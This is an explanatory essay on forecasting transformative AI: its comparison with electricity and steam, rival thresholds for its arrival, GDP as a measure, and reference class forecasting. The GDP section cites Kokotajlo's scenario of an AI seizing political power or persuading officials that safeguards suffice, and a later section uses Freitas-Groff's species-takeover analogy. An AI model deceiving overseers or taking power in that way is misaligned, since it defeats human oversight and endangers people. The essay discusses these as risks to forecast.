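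In 2004 Moser and Nicholas challenged the status of even electricity, which looks like the easiest case, as a general purpose technology. New patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so a general purpose technology ought to attract citations from many industries. Moser and Nicholas found that electrical patents drew fewer citations than other patents, and from a narrower range of fields than chemical patents did. Bekar and colleagues reply that the inventor of a washing machine doesn't cite electricity, because everyone takes it for granted. Little of the great reorganisation of factories, in which a separate motor for each machine replaced the central drive shaft, was patented either. Moser and Nicholas also left out computers and communications for lack of data.

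One proposed test for a general purpose technology is to imagine the world without it. If electricity disappeared, semaphore and fast mail could stand in for the telephone, but nothing could replace the computer. This is a better test than counting citations. Its proponents go too far, though, when they argue that evidence can prove that something is a general purpose technology but can rarely prove that it isn't. If we can rule out almost nothing, the category is a poor basis for counting past cases.

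Electricity's extremity is harder to judge. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank it below the industrial revolution because it did not change civilisation as fundamentally or measures of well-being as sharply. But a historian who credits electricity with a large part of the twentieth century's rise in income and life expectancy could reasonably rank it a level higher.

Nuclear weapons are the framework's example of a deep change in a single domain. They altered relations between great powers within a few years, but had far less effect on how people farm, manufacture or learn. This assessment is based only on their effects so far. A large nuclear war would affect every part of life, and Muehlhauser thinks that preventing one would very probably do far more good than a cure for cancer. Nuclear power is also hard to classify, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call it a general purpose technology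 but it isn't among the 24.

The Green Revolution brought high-yielding crops, fertiliser and irrigation to poor countries from the mid-twentieth century. Some people credit it with saving more than a billion lives and turning India from a country in famine into a wheat exporter. Muehlhauser repeats these claims but suggests that future developments might have a greater impact, closer to that of the industrial revolution. The Green Revolution is probably irreversible, since billions of people now depend on the higher yields. Its breadth is ambiguous because it changed only one domain, agriculture, but did so for a very large share of humanity, and the earlier draft of the framework allows for counting either the domains or the share of society affected.

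The internet has spread through most of the economy and has many spillovers, but it has not changed the trend in the long-run measures as the industrial revolution did, though it might still do so. Mokyr credits the 2005 book with the point that many applications of a general purpose technology may lie far in the future, so its early effect on productivity can understate its importance. Listing electricity, the computer and the internet separately also raises a problem of double counting, because electricity made the electronic computer possible and the computer made the internet possible. One reason to keep them separate is that they do different things. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* points out that steam supplied a new source of power, whereas the internet made communication easier.

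### One technology, a cluster or an era

All these comparisons assume that "AI" is the same kind of thing as "steam" or "the industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that a single technology initially drove each of the two great revolutions, with plant domestication driving the agricultural one and steam power the industrial one. But they say there is no consensus that any one technology caused a change of that size by itself. Clusters of technologies seem to have caused these changes, perhaps together with social conditions.

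Ancient history supports the second view. Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine, Archimedes tested predictions from precise mathematical models, and an unknown craftsman made a geared device that could add and subtract speeds of rotation. Muehlhauser notes that none of this produced an industrial revolution. Historians disagree about which other conditions an industrial revolution needed, but they seem to agree that there were several.

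AI could therefore be compared to steam, to a cluster of inventions or to a whole era. If steam alone was a minor cause of the industrial revolution, AI could be as important as steam and still fall short of Karnofsky's definition. If the right comparison is a cluster like the ones Ayres describes, the forecast also depends on progress in robots, chips and anything else required to make AI useful.

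An era is larger still. DeLong, in *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, divides economic history into successive kinds of society. "Commercial-Imperial" society lasted roughly three centuries, until 1770, and the age of steam followed. He estimates that about a fifth of the economy has been transformed every thirty years since 1870. These eras involve trade, empire and population growth as well as machines, so a new one could begin and nobody would be able to tell how much of it was due to AI. Karnofsky's wording helps a little, because AI that "precipitates" a transition has to start the change but doesn't have to cause all of it.

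Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply that AI is arguably unique because it is an underlying method that yields a cluster of technologies, such as language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. AI could then bring about a radical transformation even if no single invention ever has. They are right to reject a comparison between the whole field of AI and one machine, but this doesn't show that AI is unique, because electricity was also a cluster. It included the dynamo, the transformer and transmission lines, and it led to motors, radio and computers. Bekar and colleagues think that nearly every general purpose technology is a changing body of knowledge spread over many devices.

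A better reason to treat AI differently is that it might do research. The IMF (2025) associates industrial revolutions with the "invention of a method of invention". In the first industrial revolution, this meant finding ways to turn scientific knowledge into useful products. AI that formed hypotheses and designed experiments, as in Karnofsky's example, would be another such method. People had to develop the complementary inventions for steam and electricity, which took time, but AI could develop some of its own. Whether it can do this depends on its abilities, which we can't determine from the history of earlier technologies.

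Crops and steam engines came before the revolutions they helped to start, so Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expect AI to have effects like those of electricity before it has any like those of the industrial revolution. They think a sudden jump to the radical level is possible but very unlikely. Two cases are weak evidence for this order, and reaching one level does not guarantee reaching the next. Nuclear weapons, for example, transformed warfare eighty years ago but have not led, at least directly, to a broader transformation.

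## Where should the threshold be set?

Karnofsky thought that comparing AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions left a great deal to judgment, so his 2016 post also contains a more detailed definition. AI meets it by fitting at least one of three descriptions:

- AI that could perform "all the necessary functions of human scientists" without human help, and so develop another technology that people later widely credit as the main driver of a transition comparable to either revolution.
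- AI that can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs "and/or over 50% of total world wages".
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology centred on AI that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

He wanted the list to help people decide later whether transformative AI had arrived. He thought AI that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the short one too, though neither strictly implies the other.

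The two descriptions that mention a transition still leave most of the judgment to be made. People would have to decide whether the transition was comparable to the industrial revolution and what mainly drove it, and historians have not settled what drove the industrial revolution itself. The description of jobs and wages avoids these questions, but its "and/or" has odd results, because covering half of either is enough to qualify. Wages are far higher in rich countries, so AI that could do most office work might cover half the world's wages but well under half its jobs. Cheap robots for farm and building work might do the opposite.

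Fixing the year at 2016 keeps the threshold from moving as people's tasks change. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal point out in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024) that people take up new tasks when machines take over old ones, and they think machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. If "half of human tasks" always meant the tasks people do at the time, machines might never reach half, however much they did.

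### Abilities, potential and results

Some thresholds in use measure what AI can do, some measure the effects it would have if people used it wherever that was profitable, and others measure the effects it has already had.

Karnofsky's test of jobs and wages measures AI's ability, and in practice so does the threshold that Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee proposed in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They defined transformative AI as AI that changes society significantly by replacing people in "50% or greater" of economically useful work, and noted that the field had no agreed threshold. That definition is about results, but their survey was about ability. They asked people attending three AI conferences in 2018 when AI could feasibly do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks people were then paid to do, at least as well as a typical human, without mentioning transformative AI. They also counted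 each kind of task once, so an AI could cover half the list while covering only a tenth of the hours people work.

Other writers set the percentage higher. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the investor Vinod Khosla's figure of 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs, which comes to at least 64% of all tasks if every job has about the same number of tasks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets the threshold at machines that can perform "every economically valuable task better than humans" and would automate all labour if people used them.

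Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Karnofsky's, based her threshold on AI's potential impact in a 2020 report that forecast transformative AI partly from the computing power of the human brain. In a Future of Life Institute interview, *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she explained that economic growth was roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution and 1% after it, so she looked for AI capable of another tenfold acceleration. Her definition, quoted in Kokotajlo (2020), *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, assumes that people use the software "everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it", so AI could qualify even if every government had banned it.

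Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, used a threshold based on actual growth. He defined explosive growth as gross world product growing by 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate, and chose this threshold to check whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss Cotra's forecast. However, he described Cotra's definition as AI that "drives" growth of 20–30% a year, leaving out her assumption about full use. This changes her threshold from AI's potential effect on growth to its actual effect, and could move the date by decades if adoption is slow.

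The best-known threshold among economists also concerns results. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine problems for economists to study. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it defines transformative AI as AI that raises total factor productivity growth "by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages". It isn't clear whether three times is enough, which country and period supply the average, or how long the increase must last. This does little harm in a research agenda, which only has to tell economists roughly what sort of AI to think about, but people betting on the definition would need to agree on all three points first.

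The same three economists used a test of ability for a different purpose. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek explain in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that they asked contributors to a 2025 conference to assume that a "country of geniuses in a data center" already existed and to work out what would follow. The phrase, which comes from Dario Amodei, means millions of systems that match or exceed the world's brightest people in virtually all cognitive fields and work 10 to 100 times faster.

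The term is sometimes used for much smaller effects. In the "extreme change" scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Spread over four years, that gain is about 7% a year, less than a quarter of Davidson's threshold.

### Why one system passes the tests years apart

Suppose a company builds an AI that can do any desk job as well as a person but costs $10,000 an hour to run, a price Kokotajlo uses in an imagined scenario. The system would immediately pass a test that measures only ability at desk work, but it would fail Karnofsky's test because hiring people is far cheaper. If the price halved every year, it would take almost nine years to fall to $25 an hour.

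Firms must then put the system to use. Davidson dates the electrification of British and American factories and homes to 1880–1950. If AI spread that slowly, a system able to replace half of all work might take seventy years to do so. Even then, growth might stay below 30% because of the jobs AI couldn't do.

The order can also change. AI that could only do scientific research might speed up growth enormously without being able to do most jobs. If a government restricted such a system to military use, it would have the potential to raise growth but no visible effect on output.

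Forecasts can look further apart than they are when forecasters disagree over which test applies. Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on the chance that AGI would arrive by 2043, and described AGI as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". The judges put the chance between about 10% and 45%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) took the description to mean that such systems must already be in use on a large scale, and estimated the chance at 0.4%.

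Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got this figure by multiplying the chances of ten necessary steps. They gave one step, a massive increase in the production of chips and electricity, a 46% chance. Leaving it out raises the answer only to about 0.9%. The requirement that AI cost less than $25 an hour, which they gave a 16% chance, lowers the total more. Leaving out both requirements would give about 5%, still below the most sceptical judge's estimate. So most of this gap comes from their greater pessimism about the technology, and about wars and regulation that might delay it, rather than from the definition.

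### Two economies compared

The tests can give very different results. Suppose the world economy has grown by 8% a year for a decade, up from 3%. Total factor productivity now grows by 4% a year, up from 1%. AI could do 60% of the work that people were paid for in 2016, whether measured by tasks, jobs or wages, and would cost no more than people do. Firms have so far handed over only 30%. Economists estimate that full use would raise growth to 15%.

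Now take Britain between 1760 and 1860, and put machines in place of AI.

| Threshold | World growing 8% a year | Britain by 1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Can do the work behind most jobs or wages in a base year | Passes, at 60% | Fails, since most machines needed people to run them |
| Has replaced people in half of useful work | Fails, at 30% | Almost certainly fails |
| Would make growth ten times faster if fully used | Fails, at five times | Unknown |
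| Growth of 30% a year | Fails | Fails by a very wide margin |
| Productivity growth three to five times the historical average | Passes at three, fails at five | Depends on the period used for the average |

The imagined world fails most of these tests, but it could easily satisfy Karnofsky's short definition. By DeLong's figures, without his adjustment for new goods, world output grew 59-fold between 1800 and 2000. That much growth would take 53 years at 8% a year and less than 16 at 30%. So if "comparable to the industrial revolution" refers to the total increase in output, Davidson's threshold is much too high. The growth would also have to last. After a single decade at 8%, the economy would be only 2.2 times its starting size, and if growth then fell back to 3%, few historians would compare that decade with the industrial revolution.

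Britain's Industrial Revolution would fail a threshold of 30% growth a year, because income per person grew by only about 1.6% a year even between 1830 and 1860. But that was eight or nine times the rate of the late eighteenth century. Similarly, DeLong's figures imply that world output grew by less than 0.04% a year in the ten thousand years after farming began, which was still about thirty times faster than before. The industrial and agricultural revolutions therefore look alike, and revolutionary, only when growth is compared with the rate that came before. Davidson's 30% threshold follows from this reasoning, since it is ten times today's 3%.

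However, the increase in growth that a given multiple requires depends on the starting rate. A tenfold increase adds 0.9 percentage points a year if growth starts at 0.1%, but 27 if it starts at 3%. Treating these as changes of the same size is an assumption about growth, and it is reasonable to prefer a lower multiple now that the starting rate is higher.

The choice of starting period can also reverse the result. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity grew by 5% a decade after 1810, two and a half times as fast as in the previous two centuries, so England would fail the economists' test. But including the centuries of zero growth before 1600 lowers the earlier average to only about 0.7% a decade from 1250 to 1800. Growth after 1810 was seven times that rate, so England would pass easily.

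### GDP as the measure

Forecasters like GDP because governments publish it regularly and calculate it by broadly similar methods, so people can compare countries and decades. It also combines the effects of AI on every industry, and forecasters don't have to list human tasks or decide how well a machine must do them. A company can't make the world economy grow by 30% just by training a model to score well on a particular benchmark.

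GDP is a poor guide to some of what AI provides. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) argues that official figures do not properly reflect improvements in quality, changes in how firms work, or AI services that firms buy from abroad. New international accounting rules, agreed in 2025, treat AI as a separate kind of asset, but statisticians still have trouble valuing it. GDP also leaves out the value of free services, so it falls if a family replaces a paid tutor with a free AI, even if the child learns just as much. Coyle and Poquiz expect signs of transformation to be hard to see in current statistics.

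Adjusting for quality creates its own difficulties. Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that the AI sector contributed about $250 billion to American GDP in 2025, and that its quality-adjusted output was growing by roughly 2,600% a year (Marginal Revolution, *AI in gdp*, 2026). That $250 billion is less than 1% of American GDP, which is about $30 trillion. Suppose Americans spend the same amount on AI the next year but get 27 times as much for it. AI alone then adds about 22 percentage points to national growth if statisticians value both years' output at the first year's prices, but less than one if they use the second year's. A forecast of American growth above 20% could therefore be right or wrong depending on which prices they use, even with the rest of the economy unchanged.

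Other statistics could fill some of the gaps. Coyle, in *A world of abundance?*, suggests tracking energy consumption, shifts in employment, data use, the adoption of AI agents, and how people spend their time. Labour's share of income is another candidate. In the models reviewed in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, fully automated production would sharply lower that share and raise growth. A fall in labour's share would help distinguish AI that replaces workers from an ordinary boom, although the share can fall for other reasons.

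Kokotajlo has a more basic objection. He wants to forecast the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks it could easily come before growth speeds up. To accelerate the world economy, AI has to be cheaper than workers, and companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. Taking political power might require only one very expensive system and much less time. A dangerous AI might not even need to take power openly if it could persuade officials that the existing safeguards were working and that the people asking for more were paranoid.

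Kokotajlo cites European conquest as a precedent for a point of no return that comes before economic growth accelerates. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and in his view it was already too late for other societies to reverse this. Yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend, and its growth did not accelerate much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and accepts that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, because growth should accelerate there first, but he thought most of his argument still applied.

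Kokotajlo is right that nobody should use GDP as a warning sign, because a government that waited for 30% growth before preparing for dangerous AI could be far too late. GDP can still be a good measure of economic transformation, which is what a finance ministry needs to forecast. The point of no return is not a practical replacement, because people might pass it without noticing and could argue about its date indefinitely. Anyone worried about loss of control would do better to forecast the AI abilities that could lead to it.

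### Who could have declared it in 1800?

In 1800, a well-informed person in Britain would have had little basis for announcing an industrial revolution. Incomes had barely risen in forty years, and no government office published data on them. Visitors to the new cotton mills could see that spinning had changed, but they could not have known that the improvements would continue for two centuries or spread to almost every other industry. Historians have far better evidence and still disagree about when sustained growth began.

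Forecasters face a smaller version of this problem today. American productivity growth has recently risen from 1.5% to 2.2% a year. Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026) calculates that if the faster growth lasted a decade, GDP per person would end up 7% higher than otherwise, a substantial but hardly unprecedented gain. The new rate is about one and a half times the old one, far short of three to five times. AI may also not be responsible. Economic Innovation Group notes that the acceleration began when investment in AI was still small, and at about the same time as a burst of job changes and new businesses during the recovery from the pandemic. AI could still be contributing now, and this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

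These figures also measure labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rather than the total factor productivity used in the economists' threshold. The research organisation RAND divides growth in labour productivity into contributions from better-trained workers, more capital per worker, and total factor productivity. Building data centres could therefore raise labour productivity by giving each worker more capital, even if total factor productivity did not change. A forecaster can check labour productivity every quarter, but statisticians can only infer total factor productivity from other figures.

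A high threshold makes the result easier to recognise. If the world economy grew by 30% for three years in a row, the change would be obvious at the time. A threshold of 5% would be reached sooner, but an ordinary recovery from a recession might also reach it. However, a change as large as the industrial revolution might never reach a very high threshold.

### A question that can be settled

Brynjolfsson bet the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth in private American business, excluding farms, would average more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The terms, set out in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, specify a statistic, a threshold and an exact period, so both men can agree on who won even if they still disagree about AI.

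The bet is easy to settle partly because its terms do not mention AI. Brynjolfsson could win for another reason, such as the pandemic having led people to start better businesses. If the terms had required AI to be the cause, the two economists might have disagreed for years about who had won. It is usually better to forecast the statistic first and then separately estimate how likely AI is to have caused the result.

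A similar question about transformative AI might be: "Before 2045, will gross world product, after inflation, grow by an average of at least 10% a year over any three consecutive years, according to the World Bank's first published figures?" Averaging over three years prevents a single rebound from deciding the answer, and using the first published figures prevents later revisions from changing it. The 10% threshold is a compromise. It is more than three times the recent rate, and if growth continued at that rate for about 43 years, output would multiply 59-fold, matching the industrial revolution, but three years of such growth could not prove that it would last. The question also needs a rule for what happens if the World Bank stops publishing, because some forecasters expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

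Ability needs a separate question, because highly capable AI could exist for years before growth reached 10%. Judges could draw a random sample of tasks from the jobs people held in 2016, weight each task by the wages paid for it, and give AI systems the same time and budget as a human worker. The question would resolve as yes if employers, without knowing who had done the work, accepted the AI systems' work on tasks that made up more than half of the sample by wages. This test would be expensive, especially for physical work, and the judges would have to choose the sample before anyone knew which tasks would be easy for AI, then keep it secret.

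## What is a reference class, and how should one be chosen?

Once forecasters have agreed on an event, a threshold and a date, they still need a probability. One way to get it is to take the outside view and start from the base rate in a reference class of past cases. How well this method, called reference class forecasting, works depends on how well the forecaster chooses the cases.

### Forecasting from similar cases

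Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgment, illustrated the method in McKinsey Quarterly with a failure of his own. He and some colleagues were writing a school curriculum, and each of them, including Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, guessed that it would take about two more years. Kahneman then asked Fox how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years, and he rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team took another eight years to finish.

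Kahneman thought the accuracy of Fox's figures was a fluke, so he didn't offer the story as proof. He argued more generally that a properly chosen reference class gives a rough estimate of the answer. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), he and Dan Lovallo explained that people rarely consult one because they tend to treat each problem as unique, forecasting from their own plans and neglecting the statistics of the past.

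In a 2003 article, excerpted in *The outside view*, Lovallo and Kahneman divide the method into five steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects.
2. Find out how their results varied.
3. Guess where the new project falls within that range.
4. Estimate how reliable such guesses are.
5. Move the guess towards the class average, and move it further if such guesses are unreliable.

Suppose a city is planning a tunnel. Past tunnels cost 40% more than planned on average, but the engineers expect this one to cost only 10% more. If the correlation between such estimates and actual overruns is 0.3, the corrected forecast is 40 + 0.3 × (10 − 40), or 31%. If the correlation is zero, the city should ignore the engineers' estimate and expect 40%. These figures are invented, but planners do use the method for transport projects, largely because Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects,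 collected records of their cost overruns.

Eliezer Yudkowsky describes some of the experimental evidence in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Psychologists asked one group of people for detailed plans of their Christmas shopping, and that group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only for a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline.

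The students would have done better to repeat that last answer and ignore their plans. A plan includes only the delays the planner has thought of, whereas the record of past essays reflects illness, boredom and lost notes, even if nobody wrote them down. The record is a good guide because the student, the task and the usual causes of delay change little from one essay to the next.

### One case, many classes

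An insurer wants to know the chance that Alice, who smokes and runs marathons, will die in the next year. Smokers her age die at a different rate from marathon runners, and the insurer has too few records of people who do both. The more closely it matches people to Alice, the fewer it will find, and no one else matches her exactly.

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right class the reference class problem, and no general rule solves it. John Venn discussed it in 1866. Hans Reichenbach later recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but that doesn't help with Alice, who smokes and runs marathons, because neither group contains the other. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that some version of the problem affects every major theory of probability, including those that treat a probability as a person's degree of belief.

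Life insurers can choose reference classes by trial and error. They make thousands of forecasts, find out within a year who died, and stop using groupings that predict badly. People who forecast transformative AI can't do this because they are forecasting one event and may wait decades for the result.

### The dispute over the outside view

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was already arguing with Yudkowsky about this in 2005. Yudkowsky said that no past event was similar enough to the arrival of AI to support an outside view. Hanson proposed collecting every prediction of an event supposedly unlike any other and checking how often those events happened. Yudkowsky objected that people who invent a class after forming an opinion will invent one that supports it, and he asked why Hanson shouldn't use predictions by people whose names end in N instead.

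In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) replied that people can do statistics on any set of cases, and that even a crude outside view usually improves on the inside view because the inside view is so often bad. He compared this to how simple linear models often beat expert intuition. The comparison supports his claim less than it seems to, because researchers learned how well those models perform by testing them on many cases with known results.

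By 2010, people arguing about a coming leap in AI had put it in three reference classes and reached three forecasts. A user of the forum Less Wrong grouped belief in the leap with beliefs in the arrival of a new world, which he said had never come true. Hanson grouped the leap with rare accelerations in growth, such as farming and industry, and expected another acceleration. Yudkowsky said that, if he had to choose, he would compare it to the origin of life and the point when human design began to work alongside evolution. He called the exercise "reference class tennis". Whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that it had belonged to their class.

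Two of these classes conflict less than they appear to, because the forum user counted prophecies while Hanson counted transitions. A poor record of prophecy is a reason to distrust people who predict a new world, but it is weak evidence of how often the world changes, since almost nobody predicted farming or the Industrial Revolution.

Yudkowsky would use the outside view only when the new case resembles the past cases as closely as they resemble one another, and similar causes are at work in all of them. Student essays meet this condition, but in his opinion farming, industry and self-improving AI do not, so the experiments on students are no evidence that Hanson's method works for AI.

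Hanson replied in the comments that he had never treated his projection as settling the matter and had spent far more time on other arguments. He thought the real question was which abstractions people should rely on, and he wanted to see the track record of the ones Yudkowsky used, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson didn't usually try to end discussion this way, but thought one of his posts had.

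Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes, though he had examined the weaknesses of that method himself. His dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) points out that engineers can calculate how a bridge will behave even if its design is unlike any other. But they understand the parts very precisely, and one of the speakers admits that people who don't understand the parts will usually understand the whole even less. AI researchers are mostly in that position. Yudkowsky is right about the limits of the experiments on students, but reasoning about causes is also a weak method, and his criticism doesn't show that it works better than using a reference class.

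In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people use the term "outside view" for too many different methods. He had heard it applied to, among other things, extending a trend, deferring to a survey, adjusting for a suspected bias and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. His impression was that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and he thought people were borrowing the good reputation of reference class forecasting for methods that hadn't earned it. He recommended dropping both "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method instead. One of his examples of real reference class forecasting is Davidson's work on AI timelines, which uses four explicit classes.

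Some readers thought Kokotajlo had gone too far. One reviewer replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that it would be enough to ask what someone means by "outside view". Another kept the terms because they mark a real difference between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the first reviewer's advice sensible but stood by his own. Either way, his distinction between a reference class and an analogy is worth keeping. An analogy can rest on few cases and on looser similarities than a reference class requires. By that standard, a forecast based only on the agricultural and industrial revolutions is an analogy, even if it includes calculations.

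The best defence of using reference classes for AI is more modest than Hanson's. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff treats them as a starting point and encourages readers to adjust the results. He accepts that people will propose rival classes, but thinks some are more plausible than others and that the range of answers is informative. Listing the classes also shows which one a forecaster must rely on to reach a very high or very low probability. Two people who disagree can then argue about that class, which is more useful than exchanging probabilities.

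### Candidate classes for AI

Much of the disagreement over classes comes from using them to answer different questions.

| Class | What it might help to forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Great economic transitions | How often such transitions occur | Only two clear cases |
| Inventions that once looked important | Whether a promising invention transforms society | People choose the list with hindsight |
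| General purpose technologies | How long AI takes to spread | AI may spread differently |
| Hard research goals | When researchers achieve AGI | The goals vary greatly in difficulty |
| Prophecies of a new world | How far to trust such predictions | Little bearing on the technology itself |
| The arrival of a more capable species | What happens to less capable beings | Animals and AI differ in many ways |
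| Governments and companies | How much an organised group comes to control | They are made up of people |

The species comparison concerns what happens after highly capable AI exists, not when it will arrive. Freitas-Groff looks at what happened to other animals when a much more capable species appeared, using evidence such as the extinction of large mammals soon after humans reached new lands. His estimates of the share of other species that die out range from zero to 67%. One reason to use the comparison is that many arguments about the dangers of AI concern intelligence in general, so they ought to apply to intelligent animals too. However, humans drove other species to extinction in biological ways that may have no counterpart in AI.

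Freitas-Groff also estimates the share of other species' resources that the newcomer takes. The estimates range from almost zero to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is about 6%, but their weighted geometric mean, which gives very low values more influence, is 0.014%. Even after a forecaster has chosen the reference class, the choice of average can change the answer about 400-fold.

He estimates that between 1.25% and 17.8% of inventions that might have transformed society actually did. He acknowledges that he decided himself which inventions to include and which had succeeded.

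McKinsey Quarterly claims that planners can find a reference class even for ground-breaking inventions. Its example is the music company EMI, which invested heavily in the CT scanner in the 1970s and came to regret it. Although the scanner was new, EMI could have learned from the many companies that had tried to enter an unfamiliar market. Forecasters can likewise separate questions about AI by how well past cases inform them. A commenter on *The Outside View's Domain* suggested that the record of past research is a reasonable guide to how much progress a small team will make, but a much poorer guide to how powerful AI can become.

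### Two revolutions and three clocks

Suppose a forecaster chooses the great economic transitions as her reference class. There have been two in the last 10,000 years, so the base rate is 0.2% per decade.

This calculation gives every decade the same chance of a transition, although a few million people were alive at the beginning of the period and more than 8 billion are alive now. If transitions happen because people try new things, counting years of human life makes more sense. The populations below are rough averages, in line with the estimates DeLong used.

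| Period | Average population | Years of life lived |
|---|---|---|
| 8000 BC to AD 1 | 25 million | 0.2 trillion |
| AD 1 to 1800 | 300 million | 0.54 trillion |
| 1800 to 2000 | 2.2 billion | 0.44 trillion |
| 2000 to 2026 | 7.2 billion | 0.19 trillion |

The total is about 1.4 trillion years of life, or one transition for every 0.7 trillion. People will live a combined 85 billion years or so in the next decade, so the forecaster should expect an average of 0.12 transitions, which means an 11% chance of at least one.

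A forecaster could also count doublings of the economy, on the theory that each stage of growth prepares the next. DeLong's figures, without his adjustment for new goods, imply about 16 doublings since farming began, or one transition for every eight doublings. At 3% growth, the economy will go through 0.43 of a doubling in the next decade.

| Clock | Total so far | Next decade | Chance of a transition |
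|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 10,000 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Years of human life | 1.4 trillion | 85 billion | 11% |
| Doublings of the economy | 16 | 0.43 | 5% |

The same two events therefore give chances that differ by a factor of more than fifty. The forecaster can't choose a clock from the history alone, because each choice assumes a theory of what causes transitions. Calendar years would suit a cause such as climate, which doesn't depend on how many people are alive. Years of life make sense if transitions depend on people inventing things. The doublings clock is partly circular, since a transition that raised growth to 30% a year would produce almost four doublings in a decade and make another transition seem likely. The years-of-life clock seems the most reasonable of the three, but preferring it means relying on an inside view of how invention works.

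The starting date also matters, because the 10,000-year count, like the 300-year one, begins close to an event it includes, which makes transitions look more frequent. Starting the count 300,000 years ago, near the origin of our species, would cut the calendar rate thirtyfold, to about 0.007% per decade. The chance estimated from years of life would change much less. If an average of one million people were alive during the extra 290,000 years, they would add 0.3 trillion years of life and lower the chance from 11% to about 10%.

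Two events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if transitions occur at random and at a constant underlying rate, observing two gives a standard 95% interval of 0.24 to 7.2 for the expected number. On the years-of-life clock, the chance of a transition in the next decade could then be anywhere from 1.5% to 35%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the revolutions were probably not independent. Industry may have required farming, and nobody knows whether a third transition requires industry or whether everything that follows from industry is part of the same transition.

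People remember the two revolutions because they succeeded. This barely biases an estimate of how often transitions occur, as long as the forecaster counts all the time without one. But it would ruin an estimate of how often a promising technology leads to a transition, because that estimate must also include every promising technology that came to nothing, like Heron's steam engine. Most of those failures left little trace, and forecasters have no agreed way to decide which of the recorded failures had looked promising.

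### Keeping several classes

A forecaster who can't decide between reference classes can average their forecasts, weighting each by the probability that its class is the right guide. *Model mixing* describes the statistical version of this, Bayesian model averaging, which researchers in many sciences use to combine rival models.

Suppose she gives equal weight to the calendar clock and the years-of-life clock. Her forecast for the next decade is half of 0.2% plus half of 11%, or 5.6%. When the decade is over, she updates the weights using Bayes' rule: she multiplies each weight by the probability of what happened under that clock, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

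| | Calendar clock | Years-of-life clock | Mixed forecast for the following decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 50% | 50% | – |
| After a decade with no transition | 53% | 47% | 5.3% |
| After a decade with a transition | 2% | 98% | 10.8% |

The row for no transition lists a probability of 0.998 under the calendar clock and 0.89 under the years-of-life clock. Multiplying each by a half gives 0.499 and 0.445, and dividing by their sum gives 53% for the calendar clock and 47% for the years-of-life clock. The decade must be a new one, because she has already used the past quiet decades to work out the two rates.

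A single transition would be almost conclusive evidence for the years-of-life clock, but a decade without one barely changes the weights. The clock's weight would fall to 10% only after about 190 years without a transition. Forecasters who start with different weights will therefore still disagree at the end of their lives if they only wait to see whether a transition occurs.

Forecasters could learn faster from earlier signs. Suppose a forecaster thinks that ten years of 6% world growth would be ten times as likely if the years-of-life clock were right than if the other clock were. Seeing that growth would raise the weight she gives the years-of-life clock from 50% to 91%. But neither clock implies a probability for 6% growth, so she has to get the factor of ten from her own theory of how a transition begins. Someone with a different theory could choose two or fifty.

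Bayesian model averaging also assumes that one of the candidates is correct. If both clocks are wrong, more evidence normally shifts weight towards the one that is less wrong, and the forecaster may become confident in a bad model. She can guard against this by reserving some weight for a class she hasn't thought of, though she has to guess what it would predict.

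## How likely is AGI if it is judged like other hard research goals?

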